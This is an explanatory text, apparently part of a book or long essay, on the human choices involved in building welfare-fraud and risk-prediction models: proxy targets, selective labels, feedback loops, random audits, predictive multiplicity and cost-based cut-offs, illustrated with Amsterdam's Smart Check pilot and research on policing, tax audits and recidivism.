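Some people are missing from the records without anyone having decided to exclude them. One data scientist interviewed by Guerdan and colleagues abandoned a project to flag patients in general care who were at risk of coeliac disease. The first model predicted test results accurately, but the data scientist realised that doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill. The analyst at the benefits office has the same problem with applications that no caseworker thought worth investigating. A system in use adds to the problem because it determines which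 new cases staff investigate. The analyst may also exclude people herself if she drops files with no recorded result. If investigators often left the result blank when they found nothing wrong, dropping those files would remove many innocent applicants while keeping the guilty ones.

Merging categories can also erase the distinction a team needs. CarCorp's partners reported credit scores in ranges with different boundaries, which caused no problem until the team chose 500 as the dividing line. A range from 476 to 525 then mixed people the company wanted to find with people it wanted to leave out.

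Analysts also have to decide how to handle missing answers. If 400 old applications have no figure for rent, the analyst can delete them, fill in the average, or treat "blank" as a separate answer. Deleting them removes people who struggle with forms from the training data, though such people will keep applying. Filling in the average might assign a rent of 650 euros to a young man who lives with his parents for free. Treating "blank" as an answer can lead the model to associate blanks with errors, which may count against someone who did not understand the question. Even where the law sets standards for training data, analysts will have to make many such choices themselves.

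### What a fixed list of features leaves out

A caseworker who sees that the rent is missing from an application can phone and ask, but a model has only the recorded features and gives the same score to everyone whose features match. If 100 applicants with the same features all score 0.12, asking why their earnings vary might distinguish a woman whose employer pays late from a man with an undeclared second job, which further training on those features could not do.

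CarCorp's business analyst, whom Passi and Barocas call Ron, noted that a dealer could finance one person and not another with the same age, income and housing payment. He thought people had good credit for roughly one reason, that they had a steady income and paid their bills, but bad credit for thousands of reasons, including divorce, gambling, or unstable income in the past. The company had no way of recording most of these causes of bad credit.

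The fixed list also has advantages. Caseworkers do not ask everyone the same questions, and an applicant may reasonably not want the office to ask about her divorce. Whoever writes the list can exclude such questions for everyone.

Adding features to make up for missing information can worsen predictions when the target is a proxy. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that the training program may use a feature that helps predict the proxy but worsens predictions of the outcome of interest. Suppose the office wants to predict errors that people make, but trains on errors that investigators find. Investigators catch half of all errors in the north of the city and a tenth in the south, and people in the two areas are equally careful. Two applicants, one from each area, each have one recorded error. The southerner has probably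 made more errors, because most errors in the south go unrecorded, but the northerner is more likely to have another error found. Adding "lives in the north" as a feature therefore improves the prediction of found errors but worsens the prediction of errors made.

In their notation, Y is the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, X the features already in the model and Z a possible extra feature. The analyst should leave Z out if, among people with the same X, Z is positively correlated with Y′ and negatively correlated with Y, or the other way round. The proof assumes that the model's prediction changes linearly with Z. If the proxy differs from the truth only by random noise, more information generally helps, as is usually assumed. The analyst can calculate the correlation with Y′ from her data, but usually not the correlation with Y, because nobody recorded the errors that investigators missed. She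 has to decide what she believes about those errors, so the choice of features again depends on human judgement.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had to make most of these choices for Smart Check, its model for screening applications for social assistance, and it let the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports examine them with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* that this required trust, and that the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

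The city had good reason to try, since more than half of its investigations of applications found no wrongdoing, according to the three outlets' joint story, *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025). An investigation could involve bank statements, a summons to city hall or an unannounced home visit. Officials wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases. They projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought they could keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection.

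The model predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. It was trained on 3,400 past investigations. More than half carried that label, whereas caseworkers had normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city left gender, nationality and age out of the 15 features and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. By contrast, Lighthouse Reports had earlier found that Rotterdam's welfare model used people's mental health history, relationships and languages.

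The city tested the first model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and staff rechecked the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The city measured bias by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The model wrongly flagged 17.68% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.70% of Dutch ones. Measuring the share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged would have reversed the comparison, since the model was wrong about 39.60% of the Dutch applicants it flagged and 33.33% of the non-Dutch ones. The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

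To correct the model, the analysts changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to investigation-worthy applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one, and did the opposite for applicants who were not investigation-worthy. The gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking applications to investigate. The city's entry in the Algorithm Register, written before the live results were known, describes safeguards beyond the first employee's check of each flag. A second employee would investigate and a third would decide, and staff could still refer an application that the model had not flagged.

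The live pilot ran from April to July 2023 according to the register, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off, 0.56, was too low for a model trained mostly on investigation-worthy cases. A higher cut-off would have produced fewer flags, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The correction had targeted only nationality, and Lighthouse Reports found that it widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, a gap the city had not tested for. Reweighting also didn't change the labels officials had assigned,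 so "investigation-worthy" remained as subjective a target as before.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about another year to refine the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping was also a choice, since it returned applicants to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Comparing the model with the caseworkers is fair, but it does not show that a second version of Smart Check would have done better.

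The Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, got the city to use fewer features and to drop age. But in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equalising errors between two broad groups could leave migrant women, or those in certain postcodes, worse off without anyone noticing. He also questioned whether a city should judge people by data about others' past behaviour at all.

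De Zwart asked why the city did not instead look for people who were entitled to social assistance but had not applied. Finding them would require a different target and different records, because people who never applied do not appear in the files of past investigations.

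## How a running system shapes the data it collects

Once the benefits office starts using its model, the model's scores largely determine which outcomes the office learns. Each year staff record whether the 1,000 or so flagged applications contained a serious error, but they record no outcome for the other 9,000. When the analyst trains a new model next year, most of her new examples will be applications that the old model flagged.

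### Outcomes that nobody observes

Researchers call this problem selective labels, because an earlier decision determines which cases have a label, or recorded outcome. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) points out that a university sees grades only for the students it admits. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses the example of a court that detains a defendant until trial and so cannot find out whether he would have appeared in court if released. The literature review in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) found the problem in child welfare, hiring, financial auditing and wildlife conservation.

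Missing outcomes do little harm if staff choose cases at random, but more if they choose them for reasons that nobody records. Suppose 50 of 1,000 past applicants with steady earnings made a serious error, as did 100 of 1,000 with irregular earnings. Caseworkers investigated 200 of the irregular earners, only because their earnings were irregular, and found 20 errors. They investigated just 20 of the steady earners, each after a neighbour's tip that nobody entered in the database, and found 10 errors.

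A model trained on these 220 files will predict a 50% chance of error for steady earners and a 10% chance for irregular earners. Among the people nobody investigated, 40 of the 980 steady earners (4%) made an error, compared with 80 of the 800 irregular earners (10%). Testing the model on files held back from the 220 would not reveal the problem, because steady earners do have a higher error rate in those files.

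*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) reports such a reversal in heart patients. Doctors examine the heart's arteries with a catheter, an invasive test, only when they have reason to worry about a patient. The researchers trained three models on tested patients' electrocardiograms to predict who would receive a stent or bypass within ten days. Among tested patients, the models had AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770, where guessing gives 0.5. For untested patients, the researchers checked the scores against deaths and other serious heart events over the next 30 days. There the AUCs were 0.381 to 0.478, worse than guessing.

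Their explanation is that some heart disease does not show on an ECG. A patient with a normal ECG gets the invasive test only if something else, such as symptoms or a blood test, alarms the doctor, so among tested patients a normal ECG can be associated with disease. Models trained only on the kinds of disease that show on an ECG still had AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709. One trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, had an AUC of 0.310. Heart events are an imperfect measure of disease that doctors missed, but random errors in that measure would move an AUC towards 0.5, not below it.

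Lenders can try to fill the gap with reject inference, which estimates how refused applicants would have repaid. One version, described in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), extrapolates from accepted applicants to refused ones. It assumes that refused applicants would have repaid as often as accepted applicants with the same features. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains why the bias remains if past decisions depended on something unrecorded, like the neighbours' tips.

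De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything relevant. For example, if caseworkers never investigated pensioners, reweighting the investigated files cannot supply the missing data on pensioners. They propose using the consistency of experts' decisions to make up for some of the missing outcomes. That should help where the experts are consistently right, but it would also preserve any mistake they all make.

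The analyst can also add a bias of her own by recording "no error" for people who were never investigated. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) shows that a model does not always inherit the bias of the people who selected its data. If caseworkers investigated one group on weaker grounds than others, that group's investigated files will tend to contain fewer errors, and a model trained on those files alone may score the group lower. The model repeats the caseworkers' bias if the analyst trains it to predict their decisions or records "no error" for everyone they did not investigate.

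### A feedback loop in two districts

Retraining on such data can create a feedback loop, which the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2022) defines as a system's predictions influencing the data used to update it. A feedback loop can start by chance alone.

Suppose the office makes home visits in two districts, north and south, and 10% of applications in each contain an error. In the first 100 visits to each district, the office finds 12 errors in the north and 8 in the south. A gap at least that wide would arise by chance about 40% of the time. The office then divides its next 100 visits in proportion to the errors found so far, so it makes 60 in the north and 40 in the south, and finds about 6 more errors in the north and 4 in the south. The totals are now 18 and 12, still a ratio of 60 to 40. The second round found more errors in the north only because the office made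 more visits there, but a manager might take the result as confirmation that the north is worse.

If he instead sends all 100 visits to the district with more finds, they uncover about 10 errors, and the totals become 22 and 8. The table shows the result of each policy after ten rounds of 100 visits.

| | North: errors found | South: errors found | North's share of finds | Errors per 100 visits, north and south |
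|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 in 100 visits | 8 in 100 visits | 60% | 12.0 and 8.0 |
| Ten rounds, visits split by past finds | 72 in 700 | 48 in 500 | 60% | 10.3 and 9.6 |
| Ten rounds, all visits to the leader | 112 in 1,100 | 8 in 100 | 93% | 10.2 and 8.0 |

Dividing the number of errors found by the number of visits removes most of the false difference between the districts if the office keeps visiting both, even if it visits one less often. In the second round, it found 6 errors in 60 visits to one district and 4 in 40 to the other. Both rates are 10%, so the rates over all visits gradually converge. The division helps less if the office makes all its new visits in the north. The northern rate then falls towards 10%, but the southern rate stays at 8% because nobody has gone back to check.

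### The urn model

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled such loops mathematically for software that tells police where to patrol. In their model, red and black balls in an urn represent the recorded incidents in districts A and B, respectively. Each day an officer draws a ball, goes to the matching district and puts the ball back. If she finds a crime there, she adds another ball of the same colour.

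The simplest version assumes that the department keeps only a count of incidents, that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, and that the record includes only incidents that officers find. The second assumption favors the software, since it rules out officers looking harder in some places than in others.

If the two districts have equal crime rates, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random value, so the department could patrol forever without learning that the rates are equal. The long-run share follows a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With 12 red and 8 black, as in the benefits office, its average is 60% and its standard deviation is about 11 percentage points.

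If the two districts' crime rates differ even slightly, one district ends up with all the balls. Let x be district A's share of the balls, and let a and b be the crime rates in A and B. The chance that the next ball added belongs to A is xa / (xa + (1 − x)b). If a is 10%, b is 11% and the districts start with equal shares, that chance is 47.6%, so A's share tends to shrink. With these rates, the chance is below x for any x between 0 and 1, and A's share eventually goes to zero, although A has nearly as much crime as B.

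This result is less alarming for a real office because it may take a very long time to appear. By a rough calculation from the same formula, an urn that starts with ten balls of each colour needs more than 13,000 visits for this pull to move A from 50% to 40%. An office making 1,000 visits a year would take over 13 years, and luck in the early draws would matter more. The shift is faster when the differences are wider or the rule is winner-takes-all. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts, using estimated rates of drug use that would have justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the busier one, and let old incidents drop out of the record. Over 1,000 simulated days, the busier district's share of patrols converged on 100%. The method also matters, according to a summary of FRA's simulation by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. With crime spread evenly, a simple probabilistic model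 kept the initial imbalance, while a machine-learning model was sending every patrol to one district after 40 weeks.

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding finds in proportion to visits. If 90% of patrols go to A, the department throws away 90% of the incidents that officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. With equal crime rates, the two districts then add equally to the record. Alternatively, the department can keep every incident and divide each district's count by its chance of a visit, a method from survey statistics called Horvitz–Thompson weighting. In the benefits office's second round, 6 divided by 0.6 and 4 divided by 0.4 both equal 10. In simulations, discarding finds brought the predictions close to the true ratio, and it requires no access to the inner workings of the supplier's software. But Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that it might fail if officers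 don't find crime at the true rate, and it would not help an office whose investigators are more thorough in the north.

### What happens on real streets

The urn model leaves out the effect of patrols on crime. In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) measured this effect in an American jurisdiction of more than a million people that used PredPol, a commercial program that marks the map squares where it predicts the most crime. In November 2019, the police department added two kinds of burglary to the crimes on which the predictions were based, which changed the squares officers saw. PredPol kept calculating squares the old way in the background, so Jabri could compare squares officers were told to patrol with similar squares they were not told to patrol.

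Jabri found that patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 squares. If the model uses data on those crimes, a patrolled square will tend to look safer next time, and the loop corrects itself. She also found suggestive evidence that recorded traffic incidents increased, presumably because officers who are present notice more of them. A model that used those incidents would send officers back to the same squares. Whether the loop corrects or reinforces itself therefore depends on which offences people choose to include. Jabri also found that the patrols widened racial disparities in arrests, so even a loop that corrects itself can harm people.

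An earlier trial in Los Angeles also suggests that the source of the data matters. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared days when officers received a map drawn by an algorithm with days when they received one drawn by a human analyst, in random order. The predictions were based not on arrests but on burglaries and car thefts, which are mostly reported by victims. Arrests roughly doubled in the squares the algorithm chose, but not relative to the amount of crime there, and the ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly. The trial is weak evidence about feedback loops, however, because it lasted less than a year in each division and the two kinds of map alternated, so no separate record could build up under either one.

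Reports from the public do not solve the problem if some neighbourhoods report less. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, in which models trained on simulated victim reports predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims seldom called the police. Semsar and colleagues simulated policing using real crime records from Baltimore, and compared PredPol's method with the older practice of patrolling wherever recent crime was densest. Both methods produced feedback loops. PredPol's method was the most accurate in seven of eight scenarios and on average the fairer of the two, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse beyond the 300 days simulated. In some scenarios the patrols drifted towards White neighbourhoods, contrary to expectations from earlier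 studies. The simulated crimes happened whether or not an officer was nearby, so these results leave out the deterrence that Jabri measured.

No study seems to have followed a real feedback loop from start to finish. *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023) notes that existing studies use data mainly to validate theoretical models, and calls for records of what a system recommended, what people did about it and how the next round of training used the results. Until such records exist, the evidence for the mechanism will be much stronger than the evidence for the size of its effect. The loop is probably a greater concern for the benefits office than for a police department that predicts burglaries, because few people report themselves for an undeclared lodger. Most errors therefore enter the database only when an investigator looks for them, as the urn model assumes.

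### Systems that choose their own cases

Some systems select cases partly for what the office will learn from them. In active learning, the program selects the cases whose outcomes would be most useful for training it.

1. The analyst trains a model on a small number of cases with known outcomes.
2. The model scores a large number of cases whose outcomes nobody knows.
3. The program picks the case it is least certain about, typically the one with a score closest to 0.5.
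4. A person finds out the outcome of that case.
5. The analyst or the program retrains the model with the new case included, and the cycle repeats.

Choosing the cases with scores closest to 0.5 works well for tasks like sorting photographs, where someone can find out the outcome by looking at the picture. In the benefits office, hardly any application scores above 0.5, so the scores closest to 0.5 are usually the highest ones, and the office would end up investigating nearly the same people as before. To avoid this, the analyst could train several models on different parts of the data and choose the cases on which they disagree most.

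Bandit methods, named after slot machines, balance learning against immediate results. A gambler facing several machines wants to play the one that pays best, but can only find out which one that is by trying them all. The simplest method, epsilon-greedy, picks a case at random with a small probability, called epsilon, and otherwise picks the case with the highest predicted return. With epsilon at 0.1, the benefits office would choose about 100 of its 1,000 investigations at random.

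Other bandit methods, called optimistic, add a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate. In the table's last row, the north has an estimated error rate of 10.2% from 1,100 visits, and the south has 8.0% from 100. If the office adds twice the standard error to each, the north gets about 12.0% and the south about 13.4%, so the next visits go south. If the south's true rate is 10%, further visits will probably reveal it.

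Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested such methods with the IRS, the American tax authority. The IRS already separates random audits from targeted ones. Each year it picks about 15,000 returns at random, within groups defined by income and tax credits, and examines them almost line by line. It uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to train the model that helps select returns for targeted audits. The results of the targeted audits are not used to train that model, so this particular loop cannot form.

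Henderson and colleagues simulated different ways of choosing whom to audit, using the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as a stand-in for all taxpayers. To their surprise, always auditing the returns predicted to bring in the most money raised about as much as more elaborate methods did, but it gave badly biased estimates of how much tax the whole population was failing to pay. Even a little random selection greatly reduced the bias. They also designed a method that favours risky returns but gives every return a known chance of selection. The authority can then use that chance to weight each result, as in the correction for the urn, and get an unbiased though less precise estimate.

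### Who has to be the informative case

Under these methods, the benefits office investigates some people to learn about others. It doesn't ask for their consent, as a medical researcher normally would, and an applicant who refuses to hand over her bank statements will probably lose the benefit.

*Fairness in Algorithmic Policing* argues that the debate over racial bias has overshadowed how the benefits and burdens of policing are shared, and how consent helps make the shares fair. Random investigations have some advantages in these respects. Every applicant has the same chance of selection, selection implies no suspicion, and all applicants gain if the office makes fewer mistakes. A city council could also debate and approve the scheme in public, which is the nearest thing to consent that the office is likely to get. But the people who would be investigated need the money and may have had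 little say in the council's vote. The burden would also be unequal despite the equal chance of selection, since a visit is a greater burden on a cleaner who misses a shift than on someone who is at home all day.

Active learning is harder to defend because it singles out people with unusual lives. A self-employed person with five children is informative because the files contain few people like her, and she may be picked again next year. The office could reduce the burden by limiting how often it selects the same person, or by asking for one document instead of making a home visit. The IRS's random audits are instead more thorough than its targeted ones, and critics have objected to the burden on taxpayers who did nothing wrong.

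How much experimenting is acceptable also depends on who it could harm. A lender that wants to test whether its refusals are correct must lend to some people it expects to default. Many of them would welcome the loan, but some would end up with debts they could not repay. A court that released defendants at random would put members of the public at risk.

### The price of a random sample

The office's managers still have to decide how many cases to sample, and they can make a rough estimate of what the sample would cost. Suppose the model flags 1,000 applications, which contain 200 of the year's 500 errors, and the 100 flagged applications with the lowest scores contain 10 of those. The managers drop these 100 and instead choose 100 at random from the 9,100 applications that are now unflagged. About 3.4% of those contain an error, so the sample should find about 3. The office then finds about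 193 errors instead of 200, and investigates about 7 more people who made no error. If an average error costs the city 2,000 euros, the sample costs about 14,000 euros a year.

In return, the office learns a little about the people it otherwise never checks. If it finds three errors in a sample of 100, the total number it missed could be anywhere from about 60 to about 780, so one year's sample can reveal only a gross failure. After five years, 17 errors in 500 would narrow the range to roughly 180 to 490. The office could reach the same precision in one year by sampling 500 applications in place of the lower-scoring half of its flagged files. But if that half contains 70 errors, the office would find about 50 fewer errors that year. Amsterdam could not have made this check from the data it used for Smart Check, which came entirely from past investigations.

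The analyst also has to decide when to retrain the model and on which cases. If she waits too long, the model will apply patterns from before the savings limit changed. If she retrains every month on flagged cases alone, she will repeat the feedback loop more often. The IRS can train on its random audits alone because it has 15,000 a year, but her random sample of 100 cases, with 3 errors among them, is far too small. She would have to combine it with the flagged files and count each random case 91 times, since it stands for 91 applications. A single odd case could then distort the model, a weakness of such weights that *Don't Throw it Away!* describes. It may be wiser to use the sample only to compare the new model with the old one. She will find little guidance, because research on fairness has neglected the stage after a system goes into use, according to a survey by Black and colleagues.

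An investigator cannot learn which questions are missing from a form just by changing how cases are chosen. If the sample shows many errors among people with two employers, she has to talk to some of them to find out why. She may discover that people whose employer pays late enter the wrong month's wages, and the office could then add a question about pay dates or reword an existing one.

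## Choosing the model and the cut-off

After the benefits office has chosen what to predict and which records to use, the analyst still has to pick a training method, its settings and a cut-off. Another analyst could make these choices just as carefully and flag different people.

Careful analysts can reach very different results from the same data. The 29 teams that analyzed the red-card data split roughly two to one, and the 70 that analyzed the brain scans got widely differing results. Meyer mentions similar results from economics and from research on men's and women's participation in an online forum for scientists. He worries that analysts with preconceptions will keep trying things until the results match what they expected.

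Counting how many teams found a significant effect somewhat exaggerates their disagreement over red cards, because two teams with almost the same estimate can fall on opposite sides of the conventional threshold for significance. But the office must either investigate an applicant or leave her alone, so a cut-off there also turns small differences into opposite decisions.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

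Predictive multiplicity occurs when several models are about equally accurate overall but make different predictions about individuals. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives an example with 100 cases, which the table below adapts to benefit applications. Each model adds or subtracts a fixed number of points for irregular earnings and for a second employer, and flags any application whose total is above the model's cut-off.

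| 25 applications with | Error? | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | – | – | – | Flag |
| Second employer only | Yes | Flag | Flag | – | Flag |
| Irregular earnings only | Yes | Flag | – | Flag | Flag |
| Both | No | Flag | – | – | – |

Every model classifies 75 applications correctly. No model of this type can do better, because adding points cannot express "one or the other but not both". Yet any two of the models give different results for 50 applications, and for every applicant, at least one model would raise a flag and at least one would not.

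To measure multiplicity, Marx and colleagues start from a baseline model h₀, the one the office would normally use, and choose a tolerance ε. The competing models are all those of the same type whose error rate exceeds the baseline's by at most ε. They then calculate two quantities:

- Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one competing model contradicts the baseline: (1/n) Σᵢ maxₕ I(h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)).
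- Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the office replaced the baseline with a single competing model: maxₕ (1/n) Σᵢ I(h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)).

Here n is the number of people, xᵢ is person i's features, h ranges over the competing models, and I equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. In the table, ambiguity is 100% and discrepancy is 50%, even with ε at zero.

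Discrepancy cannot exceed 2R + ε, where R is the baseline's error rate. When two models make opposite yes-or-no predictions about a person, exactly one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Suppose the office's model flags 1,000 applications and finds 200 of the 500 errors. It is wrong about 800 applications it flagged and 300 it missed, or 11% of the total, so an equally accurate model could disagree with it on up to 22% of applications. This limit is high enough to allow two models to flag 1,000 applications each with none in common.

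Marx and colleagues found less disagreement than this limit allows, but still a lot. They used records of American defendants that the news organisation ProPublica had collected to study COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. Their baseline model was wrong about 32.7% of people. A competing model whose error rate was about one percentage point higher changed 17% of the predictions. The ambiguity, meaning the share of people who could have received a different prediction from some model within that tolerance, was 44%. Across eight datasets on reoffending and missed court dates, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. It can also differ by race. In the data on violent crime, it was 72.9% for African-American defendants and 37.2% for White ones.

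These figures are worst cases. For each person, a program searched for the most accurate model that would reverse the prediction. When Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 models with different settings instead, they found an ambiguity of only 10% in the COMPAS data. So even if an analyst tries a few settings and sees little disagreement, other models may still disagree much more.

### Recent measurements

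Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found more agreement among models. They studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending, and built 78 alternative models from records of about 17,500 releases. On average, two models agreed on 91% of prisoners. All 78 agreed on nearly 70% of prisoners, and most of the others were close to the cut-off. The models agreed this often even though they weighted the same features very differently.

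Singh and Castillo suggest that their requirements for the models may have helped. Every model had to lower a prisoner's risk score or leave it unchanged when he made progress in rehabilitation, and the models had similarly small differences in error rates between groups. But the 78 models are only a sample of the possible ones, and the COMPAS results show that a sample can miss a lot.

Small changes in the training data can also change how a model ranks people. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), Lee, Alvero and colleagues built two models to predict admission to a selective American university that differed only in that one was trained on an additional year of applications. Their AUCs on the previous year's regular applicants were 0.869 and 0.878. The models placed 73.2% of 19,545 new applicants in different tenths of the ranking, and the average difference across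 all applicants was 1.49 tenths. A difference of one tenth is a much smaller disagreement than opposite yes-or-no decisions. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) deals with this by counting only people whose estimated risk changes by at least a set amount, which somebody has to choose.

Lee and colleagues randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. When the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (uncertainty range about −0.2 to 1.1), which was not statistically significant. Only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so the experiment does not rule out an increase of about a quarter in an applicant's chances. The university also had no cut-off, and officers could admit anyone. At the benefits office, nobody looks at applications below the cut-off, so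 no one can correct for an unlucky score.

### Whether an arbitrary choice wrongs anyone

Suppose the cleaner scores just above the cut-off, but an equally accurate model would have put her just below it. She could object that the office is investigating her because of a setting the analyst happened to choose.

Marx and colleagues think that people in her position should have a say in which model the office uses and be able to contest the result. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) goes further, arguing that if good models make highly conflicting predictions about a person, none of them can reliably predict her case, however accurate they are on average. It calls such arbitrariness highly problematic when the consequences for the person are serious.

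*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2021) argues that arbitrariness is not a moral concern except in special circumstances. The office's situation somewhat supports this view. It can investigate only 1,000 people, and near the cut-off it may have no good reason to prefer one applicant to another. A lottery among the applicants near the cut-off would also be arbitrary, but many people would consider it fair.

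The special circumstances arise when several organisations use the same algorithm, or different algorithms that rely on the same data. An applicant refused by one bank for no good reason can try another, but if all the banks' models produce the same odd result, she may get no loan anywhere. This argument could also apply to the benefits office, since the cleaner has no other office to apply to. A fixed model will also give her the same score next year if her circumstances stay the same, whereas a lottery would give her another chance.

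The office could reduce the arbitrariness by combining several models into an ensemble, for example by averaging their scores. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that ensembles made predictions more stable and more accurate. Singh and Castillo object that ensembles are harder to interpret. They propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the good models assigns, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. Prisoners can seldom see how the tool works, so they would struggle to discover that another model would have treated them better. Compared with Singh and Castillo's single models, the lowest-score policy cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as likely to reoffend from 43.0% to 27.8%, but raised the share of reoffenders it missed from 17.0% to 31.1%.

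The lowest-score policy would help applicants less if the benefits office always investigated the 1,000 with the highest scores, because sparing the cleaner would mean investigating the applicant with the next-highest score.

### Deriving a cut-off from costs

The office can calculate its cut-off if it can say how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that an application contains an error, C_FP the cost of a needless investigation (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of a missed error (a false negative).

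1. If the office investigates, the investigation is needless with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − p) × C_FP.
2. If it does not investigate, it misses an error with probability p, so the expected cost is p × C_FN.
3. It should investigate when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP.
4. Rearranging gives p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a missed error is nine times as bad as a needless investigation, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10. If it is four times as bad, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20. The office would investigate the cleaner, whose score is 0.12, in the first case but not in the second.

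The cut-off depends only on the ratio of the costs. If a missed error costs the city 2,000 euros, a cut-off of 0.10 implies that a needless investigation costs about 222 euros, and a cut-off of 0.20 implies 500. That amount has to cover the investigator's time, the shift the cleaner misses, and the unpleasantness of having an official look round her flat. Investigating a real error also takes staff time, so the office should subtract the cost of that time from C_FN.

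The formula also requires scores that match real frequencies, so that about 12 in 100 applications with a score of 0.12 contain an error. Amsterdam's Smart Check probably did not meet this condition, because it was trained mostly on "investigation-worthy" cases, which likely made its scores too high. The formula also assumes that a mistake does the same harm whoever the applicant is, although a needless investigation may do much more harm to someone who is ill or afraid of officials.

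### When capacity sets the cut-off

The office in the example never stated how it weighed missed errors against needless investigations. It had staff for 1,000 investigations and flagged the 1,000 applications with the highest scores. About 10% of the applications just above the cut-off contained an error, so the office was acting as though a missed error were nine times as bad as a needless investigation.

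If a budget cut then leaves staff for only 500 investigations, the cut-off might rise to 0.20. The office would now be acting as though a missed error were only four times as bad as a needless investigation, even though no manager had changed her mind about either mistake. A rise in applications could have the same effect.

If staff can investigate only 1,000 applications, and the harms and benefits of an investigation are the same for everyone, the best ones to investigate are those with the highest scores. But managers could still work out the cut-off they would choose without that limit. If it would flag 1,500 applications, they have an argument for hiring. If it would flag 600, the other 400 investigations do more harm than good by the managers' own valuation, and staff could spend that time helping people fill in the form.

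### What automated model selection leaves to people

An analyst can let software choose the model. She specifies the methods and settings it may try, and the program trains a model with each combination, tests the models on cases it has held back, and keeps the one that scores best on a performance measure. The program settles the method, the settings and the weight of each feature, but people have to choose the measure, which involves judging how serious each kind of error is.

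Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is a poor measure for the benefits office. A model that flagged nobody would be right about 95% of applications, while the model that finds 200 errors is right about only 89%. Accuracy counts a missed error and a needless investigation equally, which implies a cut-off of 0.5. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of erroneous applications that the model flags and the share of correct ones that it leaves alone. When 5% of applications contain errors, this measure counts a missed error 19 times as heavily as a needless investigation, which implies a cut-off of 0.05. An analyst could pick either measure from a menu without realising that she had chosen how to weigh the two mistakes.

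For people released from Catalan prisons in 2019, the existing RisCanvi model was 71.5% accurate but missed 84.3% of those who reoffended. Singh and Castillo's single models were 64.6% accurate on average but missed only 17.0%. Their balanced accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 55.3% for RisCanvi. A program would therefore have kept RisCanvi if it chose by accuracy and replaced it if it chose by balanced accuracy.

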